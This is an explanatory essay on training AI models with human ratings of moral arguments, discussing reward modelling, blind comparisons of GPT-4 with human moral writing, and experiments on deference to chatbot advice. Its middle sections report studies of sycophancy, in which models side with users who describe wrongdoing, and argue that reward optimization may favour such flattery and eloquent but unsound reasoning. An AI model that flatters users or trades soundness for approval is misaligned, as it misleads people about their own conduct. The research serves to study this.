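# Convincing or Sound? Training AI Systems on Ratings of Moral Arguments

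## Valid, sound and convincing arguments, and how ratings train a model

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write moral arguments on request, including reasons to keep an awkward promise, give up meat or support a new tax. Developers shape how these models write partly by showing people several outputs, asking which is best, and training the model to produce more of what people choose. Each choice records which argument a reader preferred, but not whether the argument's premises are true or whether its conclusion follows from them. Training on these choices may or may not improve the model's arguments in those two respects. The terms for these distinctions come from elementary logic.

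### One argument in four versions

An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that the premises should support. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. Neither property depends on who reads the argument. An argument is convincing if people rate it highly or if it moves them towards its conclusion, so the same argument can convince one reader and not another.

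Suppose Ana has promised to drive her neighbour Ben home from hospital on Saturday evening, and a friend now offers her a concert ticket for the same night. Four arguments all conclude that she ought to drive Ben home. The plain version runs:

"Someone who has freely made a promise, and whom nobody has released from it, ought to keep it unless there is a reason of comparable weight not to. Ana freely promised to drive Ben home, and nobody has released her. The only reason not to drive him is a concert, and that reason is not of comparable weight. So Ana ought to drive Ben home."

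This argument is dull and valid, and most people would grant its premises, so it looks sound. But to call it sound, we would have to know that the premises are true, and philosophers dispute even the first. A strict utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best total consequences, would deny that a promise binds in its own right.

An eloquent version keeps the same premises and the same inference:

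"A person ought to keep a promise unless the person they made it to releases them or there is an equally strong reason to break it. Ana freely promised to drive Ben home, and he hasn't released her. Her only reason to break the promise is an evening of music, which matters very little by comparison. So she ought to drive him home."

The invalid version is eloquent too:

"A promise made under threat isn't binding. But nobody threatened Ana. She stood in her own kitchen and freely gave a frightened man her word. That word binds her, and she ought to drive him home on Saturday."

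Things other than threats can also cancel a promise. If Ben rang on Friday to say that his sister would collect him, every premise would still be true, but Ana would not owe him a lift. The argument is therefore invalid, because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false.

The version with a doubtful premise reads: "Everyone ought to keep every promise, no matter what. Ana promised to drive Ben home. So she ought to drive him home." The inference is valid, but the first premise implies that Ana should drive past a bleeding stranger to be on time, which few people accept. Ana may still have a duty to drive Ben home, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. So agreement with the conclusion is poor evidence about whether the argument is sound.

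Raters who prefer the eloquent version to the plain one are responding to wording, because nothing else differs. Appeal means anything that raises an argument's rating, or persuades its readers, without making it sounder, such as fluency, length, tone or flattery. A little appeal does no harm, and a vivid sentence may even help a reader understand a true premise. Appeal becomes a problem when raters prefer the invalid version to the plain one. Moral sophistry is moral argument that persuades through appeal while its reasoning or premises are defective, whether or not anyone intends this.

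### The complaint in Plato's Gorgias

Plato raises this worry in the *Gorgias*, where Socrates asks Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, what his art produces. Gorgias answers that it produces persuasion, in law courts and public meetings, about what is just and unjust. Socrates points out that teachers also persuade, since someone who teaches arithmetic persuades the pupil about numbers. He then gets Gorgias to agree that learning differs from believing, because only belief can be false. Some persuasion must therefore yield knowledge and some only belief, and Gorgias concedes that rhetoric yields belief. In W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, rhetoric on right and wrong is "a producer of persuasion for belief, not for instruction". Socrates reasons that a speaker could not instruct so many people in such important matters in so short a time.

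Gorgias boasts that he visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept treatment when the doctor could not. He also claims that an assembly choosing a physician would pick the orator over the doctor. In the first case, the patients get the right treatment without understanding the reasons for it, while in the second, the assembly gets the wrong physician. Persuasive skill can produce either outcome equally well, and the audience cannot tell from the speech alone which one it is getting.

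McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, extends the comparison to AI. A language model will argue that eating meat is wrong and, on request, that it is unobjectionable, without being committed to either view, much as a sophist for hire would. McKenna does not think it irrational to change one's mind on reading such an argument, since a reader who responds to good reasons is updating on evidence like anyone else. That seems right, so persuasion by a machine is not bad in itself. It matters whether the training that makes the machine persuasive also favours good reasons.

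### From a preference to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a stand-in for them, score highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that became standard. This OpenAI paper introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

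They started from GPT-3, which had learned to do little besides predict the next piece of text on the internet, and first trained it to imitate answers that people had written. Then about 40 contractors, whom the company had picked with a screening test, ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt by preference. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking yields a lot of data.

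Those comparisons train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the network until the differences between its numbers match the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, became the backbone of reward modelling. Say that the eloquent promise argument scores 2 and the plain one scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks the eloquent one; equal scores would give 50%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing. The numbers carry only the order of the answers and the distances between them, so a batch of four unsound arguments still has a winner, and the winner still earns a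 reward.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, and no person rated the answers. The objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model's outputs depart from those of the model before reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that some restraint like this is necessary because the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and optimizing hard for a proxy weakens its link to the real goal (the Goodhart effect). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers of production systems usually repeat the procedure, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model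 each time.

That single number leaves out much of a reader's opinion. A choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred one. Preferences also drift while people are labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and have several dimensions that the score combines into one. A rater who found the eloquent promise argument more moving and the plain one better reasoned has to pick, and the reward model never receives the explanation. Raters also disagree with one another. The InstructGPT contractors who supplied the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and a reward model predicted the choices of raters it had not learned from with about 70% accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of "human values".

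None of this shows that ratings work against truth, and the InstructGPT results suggest the opposite for ordinary tasks. Raters preferred the largest model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, the trained models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the instructions asked raters to consider truthfulness, and a careful rater can catch an invented detail in a summary by checking the source. A rater judging a moral argument has no such text to settle whether every promise binds. Lambert describes this stage of training as largely a matter of style. He means it as praise, since tone and format do much to make a chatbot usable, but style is also what separates the eloquent promise argument from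 the plain one.

### Quality ratings and belief shift

Studies of persuasive AI measure readers' responses in two ways that are easy to confuse. A quality rating is a rater's judgment of how good or convincing an argument is, given as a score or as a preference between two arguments. A belief shift is the change in a person's stated view after reading an argument. Researchers measure it by asking for the view before and after, or by comparing readers with a control group that did not see the argument.

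An argument's rating can differ from its effect on the reader's opinion in either direction. Someone who already thinks Ana ought to drive Ben home may rate the eloquent argument nine out of ten without changing their view, because they already hold it. Someone who was set on the concert may find the plain argument preachy and rate it three, yet be less sure about the concert afterwards. In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) treat ratings of convincingness as a proxy for persuasion and changes in attitude as the direct outcome, and they warn that a message can be rated highly persuasive without changing the reader's stance. Researchers use both measures. El Baff and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, had a model rewrite political arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers and reported that people rated the rewrites as more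 effective. Bai and colleagues instead found that model-written messages on topics such as assault weapons and carbon taxes changed participants' opinions.

Ouyang and colleagues used quality ratings as the basis for RLHF, but the mathematics also allows a developer to use belief shift as the reward. A rating can reward an argument for agreeing with the rater. A belief shift does not show whether the reader weighed the reasons or deferred, adopting the view because the adviser seemed to hold it.

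### Why ethics is a hard case

For some subjects, developers can reward a model without using readers' ratings. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer, and the result of the check is the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual checks as proof checkers such as Lean for mathematics, unit tests for code, and database lookups for factual questions. The guide acknowledges that these checks are imperfect, since a program can pass a weak set of tests and still be wrong. But the quality of the writing doesn't affect the result, so an elegant proof with a gap in it still fails.

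Part of a moral argument could be checked the same way. Once someone has translated the four promise arguments into formal notation, which itself takes judgment, a proof checker could accept the plain, eloquent and doubtful-premise versions and reject the invalid one. It could not determine whether every promise must be kept whatever the consequences, because that is a premise, and judging premises takes some other method.

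The obvious substitute for a proof checker is an expert. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) is a benchmark based on the observation that mathematics and coding problems often have objectively correct answers, while moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. It uses about 23,000 criteria for good reasoning, written by 53 specialists in moral philosophy and covering 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. As a test, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The criteria grade the reasoning and leave the verdict open, which is attractive in a rubric, but they provide no correct verdict to check an answer against.

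Other philosophers have found fault with the rubrics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, report that 44% of the human-written ones break the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. For the same cases, considerations found only in model-written rubrics outnumbered those found only in human-written ones by more than two to one. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the counts depend partly on how another model matched the considerations. Still, competent people can dispute and extend the human-written rubrics, so they aren't answer keys.

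Turning such a rubric into a reward adds more judges. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on MoReBench with methods used for verifiable rewards, and the best method raised one small model's score on the main set from 0.37 to 0.67. GPT-5, which they describe as the benchmark's usual judge, was too expensive to use at every step, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its verdicts. The smaller model agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the main set and 69% for the part that tests reasoning within particular ethical theories. Philosophers wrote the criteria, but the reward came from a small model trained to copy how GPT-5 applied them, so it is checkable only in the sense that a program can compute it.

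*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) raises a more basic difficulty. It argues that benchmarking requires a ground truth to compare against, and even experts disagree about whether ethics has one. A moral realist, who holds that there are moral facts, would say that a rating doesn't show whether the premises are true, since raters might unanimously admire an argument that begins from a falsehood. An anti-realist, who denies that there are such facts, would say that a rating doesn't show whether the raters would still accept the premise after learning the relevant facts and seeing what else it commits them to. Both can reject the argument about threats without settling that dispute, because Ben's phone call on Friday is enough reason to reject it.

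## What people reward when they rate moral reasoning

No proof checker can confirm the premises of a moral argument, so a developer who trains a model on ratings depends on whatever the raters respond to. Psychologists can study these responses directly. In some studies, they show people moral writing by a model and by a human, without saying who wrote which, and ask which is better. In others, they vary what a model tells people about their own conduct and see which version people prefer.

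### Blind comparisons with students

A Turing test asks whether a judge can tell a machine's answers from a person's. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues proposed a version about morality. A machine might fail this test by sounding morally better than a person, so they added a comparative version, which the machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran modified forms of both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

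The researchers used ten short descriptions of an act and asked why each act was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts did harm, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course wrote answers, and trained raters picked the best one for each act. An answer had to be at least 150 characters long and give a moral reason, and the raters also scored how much they agreed with it. GPT-4 answered the same questions with a limit of 600 characters, because its earlier attempts were much longer than the students' answers. The researchers kept its first answer to each question, corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", which had opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

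Then 286 American adults read the ten pairs of passages side by side. For each pair they answered ten questions by choosing one passage or stating no preference. Four questions asked which passage they agreed with more and which seemed more rational, emotional or biased. The other six asked which author seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, virtuous, fair or compassionate, or seemed the better person. They had not been told that a machine was involved. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the passages, 153 participants said undergraduates and only seven suspected an AI.

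GPT-4 won on seven of the ten questions. We can measure its lead on each question as the number of pairs in which a participant chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. A participant who chose GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither once would give GPT-4 a lead of three. The average lead was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.4 for rationality, 2.1 for agreement, 1.5 for trustworthiness, and a little over one for virtue, fairness and being a better person. Compassion was a tie, and the differences in emotion and bias were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = 0.64), but that statistic reflects how consistently participants favoured GPT-4. The median lead was modest, at 1.4 out of a possible ten.

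None of the ten questions asked whether the reasons given supported the verdict. The question about rationality came closest, but participants' answers to it correlated with their answers about virtue, trustworthiness and the other qualities strongly enough for the researchers to average all ten into one quality score. Participants could have formed one general impression and reported it ten times, or they could have judged each quality separately and found that good moral writers tend to have them all.

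In the second part of the experiment, the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. The typical participant got seven out of ten right, although the researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. Success ranged from 58% for a passage about arson to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Asked how the passages differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice, 70% length, 58% how emotional the explanation was, and 48% how rational it was. People gave these answers after learning about the chatbot, so some may have been explaining a guess. Still, the two cues they mentioned most, word choice and length, can change while an argument's reasoning stays the same.

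### Whether the wording or the reasons won

In November 2025 the same journal published a reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, whose title states its thesis. Its abstract describes the original experiment and reports no new result, but the original data lend the thesis some support. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, a quarter longer than the students' 324. Aharoni and colleagues chose not to match the lengths because they wanted to test GPT-4 as people normally encounter it. They also concede that style and content are hard to separate, since readers use word choice to judge a message's meaning and quality.

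Style alone may not explain GPT-4's lead, which was about twice as large for the harmful acts as for the breaches of convention, although the same model wrote about both. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have justified its verdicts on the harmful acts more impartially and with more nuance. But formal prose may suit a passage about a robbery better than one about a T-shirt, in which case style could still account for the difference.

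The passages about the robbery show why the ratings can't settle this. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger, and that he took a hard-working person's money to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the man violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy by using force and intimidation, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm. The description of the act mentions neither hard work nor addiction, so the student added two facts and GPT-4 added one. GPT-4 also identified more precisely what was wrong with the threat. A participant who chose its passage might have noticed this or might have just liked the sound of "personal autonomy", and the researchers would have recorded the same choice either way.

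Students are also a weak benchmark for moral writing. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 participants rated advice from both on 50 ethical dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance.

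That result makes it hard to explain GPT-4's earlier win by its opponents' inexperience. But the participants had no answer key to check the advice against, so their ratings of "morally correct" and "accurate" are judgments, as their ratings of "trustworthy" are. A newspaper columnist also writes partly to interest readers who don't share the problem, and someone who wants a direct answer may rate him lower for it. Another comparison with the same column, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example to write from, so that differences in prose would not explain the ratings.

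People don't always favour moral reasoning written by AI. *A moral Turing test* (2026) had participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices by humans and by language models, including two versions of the older GPT-3.5. Participants identified the source more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and overall they didn't agree more with either source. The preference in the earlier experiments may therefore depend on the model, the task or the question, since agreeing with a justification is narrower than admiring its author.

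### The language of principle

GPT-4's appeal to rights and autonomy in the robbery passage is typical of how models write about ethics. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures this habit with Lawrence Kohlberg's scale from developmental psychology, which sorts moral reasoning into six stages by the kind of reason a person gives. People cite punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles such as rights and social contracts at stages 5 and 6.

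Kasat and colleagues put six dilemmas to 13 models, either plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, or with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers, placing 86% at stage 5 or 6 and 10% at stage 4. For human adults, Kasat and colleagues give rough figures of 20% at the top two stages and 50% at stage 4. Even the smallest model averaged 5.17. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer instead of a plain one raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61, which was not statistically significant. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have picked up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning from training without the development that normally lies behind it in people.

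The results support the first half of that claim better than the second. The scale classifies answers by the kind of reason they give, so an answer can reach stage 6 by invoking human dignity even if its conclusion doesn't follow. Kasat and colleagues also used language models to do the classifying. They compared three models to check reliability, but models trained on similar text may agree because they respond to the same vocabulary.

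It is also unclear why a model that reasons well should resemble the average adult. Kasat and colleagues expected genuine moral development to bring models towards stage 4, as it does most people. But a model trained on a lot of philosophy might argue from principles from the start without faking it, much as a philosophy lecturer does. Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that they were not reasoning about each problem, but two stage 5 answers can give quite different reasons.

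Their most direct evidence of incoherence is what they call moral decoupling, in which a model justifies itself with stage 5 or 6 reasons but chooses an action that fits stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Such a mismatch would be a defect in an argument. But Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and two people at the same stage can reach opposite decisions about the same dilemma, so assigning a stage to an action takes a further judgment. Across all the models, reasons and choices were strongly associated.

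Kasat and colleagues attribute the lofty vocabulary to alignment training such as RLHF, because they think raters reward talk of rights and universal principles. The models with that training did use a richer moral vocabulary than the others. But the researchers compared existing models and did not train any with and without human ratings, and the type of training had no statistically significant effect on the stage a model reached (p = 0.065). Their explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the blind comparisons, in which people preferred the passages with this vocabulary.

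### Taking the rater's side

Participants in the blind comparisons judged the conduct of strangers, but people who ask a chatbot for moral advice often describe something they did themselves, and a reply can please them by approving of it. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

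For one test, described in the October 2025 preprint of the article, Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether the poster was in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, cleared the poster in 51% of them on average. The forum's verdict came from its top comment and, as the researchers acknowledge, probably reflects American norms. The set included no posts that the forum had excused, so this figure can't show whether the models were too harsh on other posters.

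The preprint also reports two randomized experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each read either GPT-4o's approving reply or one that told them they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The journal article reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

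The table gives the differences between people who got the approving model and people who got the disapproving one. The scale for trust runs from 0 to 7, and all the others run from 1 to 7.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
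| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morality | +0.61 | +0.45 |

In both experiments, the approving model changed people's view of their own conduct more than it raised their rating of the response, and both changes went in the same direction. In the imagined disputes, that direction was away from the forum's verdict. The live conflicts have no verdict to compare against, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, and some of those participants may have been in the right.

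Cheng and colleagues controlled for style more carefully than the earlier comparisons did. For the imagined disputes, they had GPT-4o write the disapproving replies in the same style as its approving ones, using arguments from people on the forum. They also produced a chatty, friendly version and a more machine-like version of each reply. Friendliness didn't change how right participants thought they were in the dispute, though it had some effect on their trust in the model's morality and their willingness to use it again. Adjusting for the dispute, demographics, personality and attitudes to AI made almost no difference to the main results.

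The live chat compared an approving model with one instructed to treat the person's behaviour as unjustified and unacceptable. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that condemns them, and the preprint's experiments had no neutral or balanced model to separate that dislike from a liking for approval. The gap shows that the side a reply takes can change its rating, but it overstates how much people would prefer flattery to tactful and balanced advice.

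People were also poor at noticing the bias. Participants described the approving model as "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often whichever model they had talked to. Asking raters to reward impartial advice may therefore help less than developers hope. The approving model's replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Leaving out the other side's reasons is kind to the reader, but it is also a flaw in an argument about who was in the wrong.

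### What a reward model would learn from these ratings

A reward model gives weight to any feature that helps predict which answer raters will choose. Trained on the choices in the Moral Turing Test, it could learn to reward length, formal wording or talk of rights, or it could learn to recognize the more exact account of what is wrong with a threat. The ratings don't show which of these features raters preferred, because GPT-4's passages had all of them. Simple features like length may be easier to learn, and they are certainly easier for a language model to produce more of once training rewards them.

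The live-chat experiment allows a rough estimate of how much approval raises a reply's reward. Participants rated the approving model's quality 0.46 points higher than the disapproving model's, and the reported confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random rating of the approving model would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. If we treat that as the chance that a rater prefers the approving reply, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that reply a reward 0.37 higher. Real raters compare two replies side by side, so the true figure could be larger or smaller.

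A difference of 0.37 is small, and a rater who cares about something else will often choose the other reply. But a model can gain this advantage on nearly every question about the user's own conduct. Cheng and colleagues think optimizing for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. In their experiments, they found the preference that would drive such a change, but they did not train a model on the ratings they collected.

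The choice of raters also matters. A contractor who ranks replies to a stranger's question has no conduct of their own to defend, so they should be less inclined to reward approval than a user rating a reply about their own quarrel. The contractor could still mistake fluent, principled wording for good reasoning. Instructions to check the reasoning might help, as might raters trained to do so.

Suppose Ana went to the concert, left Ben at the hospital and now asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. One reply briefly says that she had made a promise, that nobody had released her from it and that a concert wasn't reason enough to break it. A longer reply talks about autonomy and the right to set boundaries, concludes that she honoured her own needs, and never mentions how Ben got home. If Ana rates the replies herself, length, wording and approval of her choice all favour the longer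 one, and a reward model trained on many ratings like hers would probably score it higher too.

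## Moral advice given with good reasons, bad reasons or none

Ana, who went to the concert, would probably prefer the reply that excuses her. A developer who distrusts ratings like hers could instead train a model on how much its replies change readers' beliefs. This training would favour good arguments if readers weighed the reasons they were given, but not if they deferred to whoever gave the advice.

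*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people defer to a chatbot's moral advice or weigh its reasons. It illustrates deference with a physicist who tells us that matter has more than four phases. We believe her without checking because she seems to know. It illustrates weighing reasons with a friend who advises you not to buy an expensive mountain bike because you only want to cycle five flat, paved miles to work. You can see that she is right even if you think little of her taste in bikes. People can also do both, giving some weight to a friend's opinion and some to her reasons.

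Deferring to a physicist about physics is sensible, but many philosophers think that deferring to someone about ethics is not, because a person who believes that eating meat is wrong solely on a priest's word doesn't understand why it is wrong and gets no practice at working such things out. Deference also creates a practical problem for developers. Someone who defers changes their belief as much for an unsound argument as for a sound one, so developers can't use the size of the change to judge the argument.

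### A philosopher, a chatbot and a bad chatbot

The first experiment tested whether advice persuades more when it comes from a more trusted source. The researchers gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

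Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points lower than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. They rated the quality of the altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39. Nobody answered without advice or before reading it, so one kind of advice could account for most of the 13-point gap.

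The second experiment, with 490 people, measured participants' views before and after they saw advice. Participants thought they were testing a new chatbot called AdviceAI. It was GPT-4o with hidden instructions either to be very useful or to look useful while being useless. The useless version advised one participant, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. After two exchanges, participants rated the useless version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version. Everyone then saw ready-made advice about a dilemma they had answered at the start, either the laptop or a used car.

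Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, counting moves in either direction. Landes and colleagues had picked these two dilemmas because the advice had worked on them in the first experiment, so the change would probably be smaller on a typical dilemma. Participants who had talked to the useless version said they were less willing to follow its advice, but they changed their answers about as much as the others did. The lack of a measurable difference counts against the idea that people defer to a source because they trust it. Either the reasons in the advice persuaded participants, or participants deferred to any advice that looked sensible.

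### Three ways to recommend selling the laptop

The third experiment compared those explanations by changing the reasons while keeping the recommendation the same. Its 663 participants, again in the UK, answered a dilemma, talked to the useful version of AdviceAI and then read advice to choose the selfish option. GPT-4o wrote three versions of this advice.

The version with good reasons came from the earlier experiments. For the laptop, the reasons were that another $100 could pay for education or newer technology, and that the uncle would probably see the sale as a smart financial move. The version with no reasons recommended selling for more money, then restated the dilemma in neutral terms to match the length of the others. In the version with bad reasons, the reasons were that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200, along with the predictions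 of fortune-telling squirrels.

The recommendation without reasons moved participants 6.94 points towards the selfish option. The absurd reasons moved them 6.93 points towards the altruistic option, which the chatbot had argued against. The effect of good reasons did not differ significantly from that of no reasons. Participants who read either of those two versions went from 25.3 to 16.9 on average, so they still favoured the altruistic option, though less firmly.

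Judging by the published averages, advice with good reasons moved people about ten points, roughly three more than the bare recommendation. The reported test statistics give a 95% confidence interval for that gap of about −1 to +7 points, so good reasons may have made no difference, or they may have doubled the effect of the recommendation. Landes and colleagues write in one place that they found no evidence of a difference, which is accurate, but in another that the two kinds of advice were "just as persuasive", which is more than the data can support.

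### Ratings noticed the reasons

Participants also rated AdviceAI's trustworthiness and quality and their own willingness to follow its advice. All three ratings were highest for good reasons, lower for a bare recommendation and lowest for absurd reasons. Participants who read the good reasons were also more likely than those who read none to say that the chatbot had justified its recommendation well and that its reasons had made them rethink their answer. However, their answers had not reliably moved further than those of participants who read no reasons.

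A model trained on these ratings would learn to give reasons instead of restating the question. A model trained on belief shift would learn to avoid absurd reasons, such as those involving talking squirrels, but it would get little or no extra reward for adding a reason to a bare recommendation. It could do nearly as well by taking a side confidently and padding out the reply. In this experiment, the ratings were a better indicator than belief shift of whether the advice contained reasons.

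But they didn't measure whether those reasons were any good. The advice to sell doesn't explain why $100 should outweigh a promise, and its claim that the uncle will understand is only a guess. Like the argument that Ana should drive Ben home because nobody threatened her, it leaves out the consideration that could defeat it. It was still rated above a plain restatement. Part of the difference may also be due to the prose, because the version without reasons was stilted and referred to the uncle as "a family member, in this instance, your uncle". Matching the length removes one source of appeal, but the wording can still vary.

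In the first experiment, altruistic advice scored 40 points higher than selfish advice, though both came with reasons. Much of a rating may therefore reflect whether the reader likes the conclusion.

### Did people defer?

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a chatbot one piece of advice at a time, accepting each recommendation unless its justification contains a red flag (a "defeater" in epistemology), such as a sentient laptop. The researchers compare this with glancing over an email a chatbot has drafted to check that it seems good enough to send. This would explain why the chatbot's record didn't matter, absurd reasons did, and ordinary reasons added so little.

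Another possible explanation for the last of these is that participants weighed the good reasons and found them weak. Landes and colleagues call the reasons good only "prima facie", meaning at first sight, and someone who thinks a promise to an uncle is worth more than $100 has no reason to break it on hearing what $100 could buy. The bare recommendation also contained the strongest reason for selling online, because it included both prices. Participants who reconsidered the dilemma could have weighed that reason without deferring to anyone. Most participants denied that the chatbot's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. Landes and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what people report and how they behave, but some of the participants may have been right.

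The third experiment also used only selfish advice, because it had moved people further in the second. The first experiment's ratings suggest that people regard such advice with suspicion, which might make them discount its reasons. Everyday dilemmas like the laptop are also easy to understand, so readers had little to learn from the reasons. A chatbot explaining a hard question in medical ethics could raise points the reader had never considered. Landes and colleagues suspect that people would defer more in such cases, though reasons might also have more influence.

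The backfire is less certain than the other findings because the researchers had not predicted it when they registered the study. The study also had no group that answered the dilemma twice without reading advice. If people tend to move towards the generous answer the second time they are asked, the absurd reasons may have had no effect, and the bare recommendation would have had an effect larger than seven points.

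A stronger test of deference would compare a good argument with a poor but not ridiculous one for the same conclusion, on a question where the good argument tells readers something new. If both moved readers equally, that would be strong evidence that they were deferring. The laptop experiment does show that training on belief shift can reward a recommendation with no supporting argument, so belief shift alone is a poor training signal.

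### Other experiments on reasons and advice

A larger study found the same pattern on a more famous dilemma. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2026), in *Justification optional*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Participants saw advice with or without a short argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. They accepted advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whichever source it was attributed to. The version with an argument was also longer, which should have favoured it. In a preprint of the same study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the researchers add that people who followed the advice found it more plausible when it came with an argument. The argument raised their rating of the advice without increasing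 its effect on judgments.

Krügel and colleagues explain this differently from Landes and colleagues. They suggest that people follow advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, whether or not it comes with an argument and whether it comes from a machine or a person. In 2023, the same three researchers reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* that ChatGPT sometimes argued for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, and that its advice influenced people's judgments.

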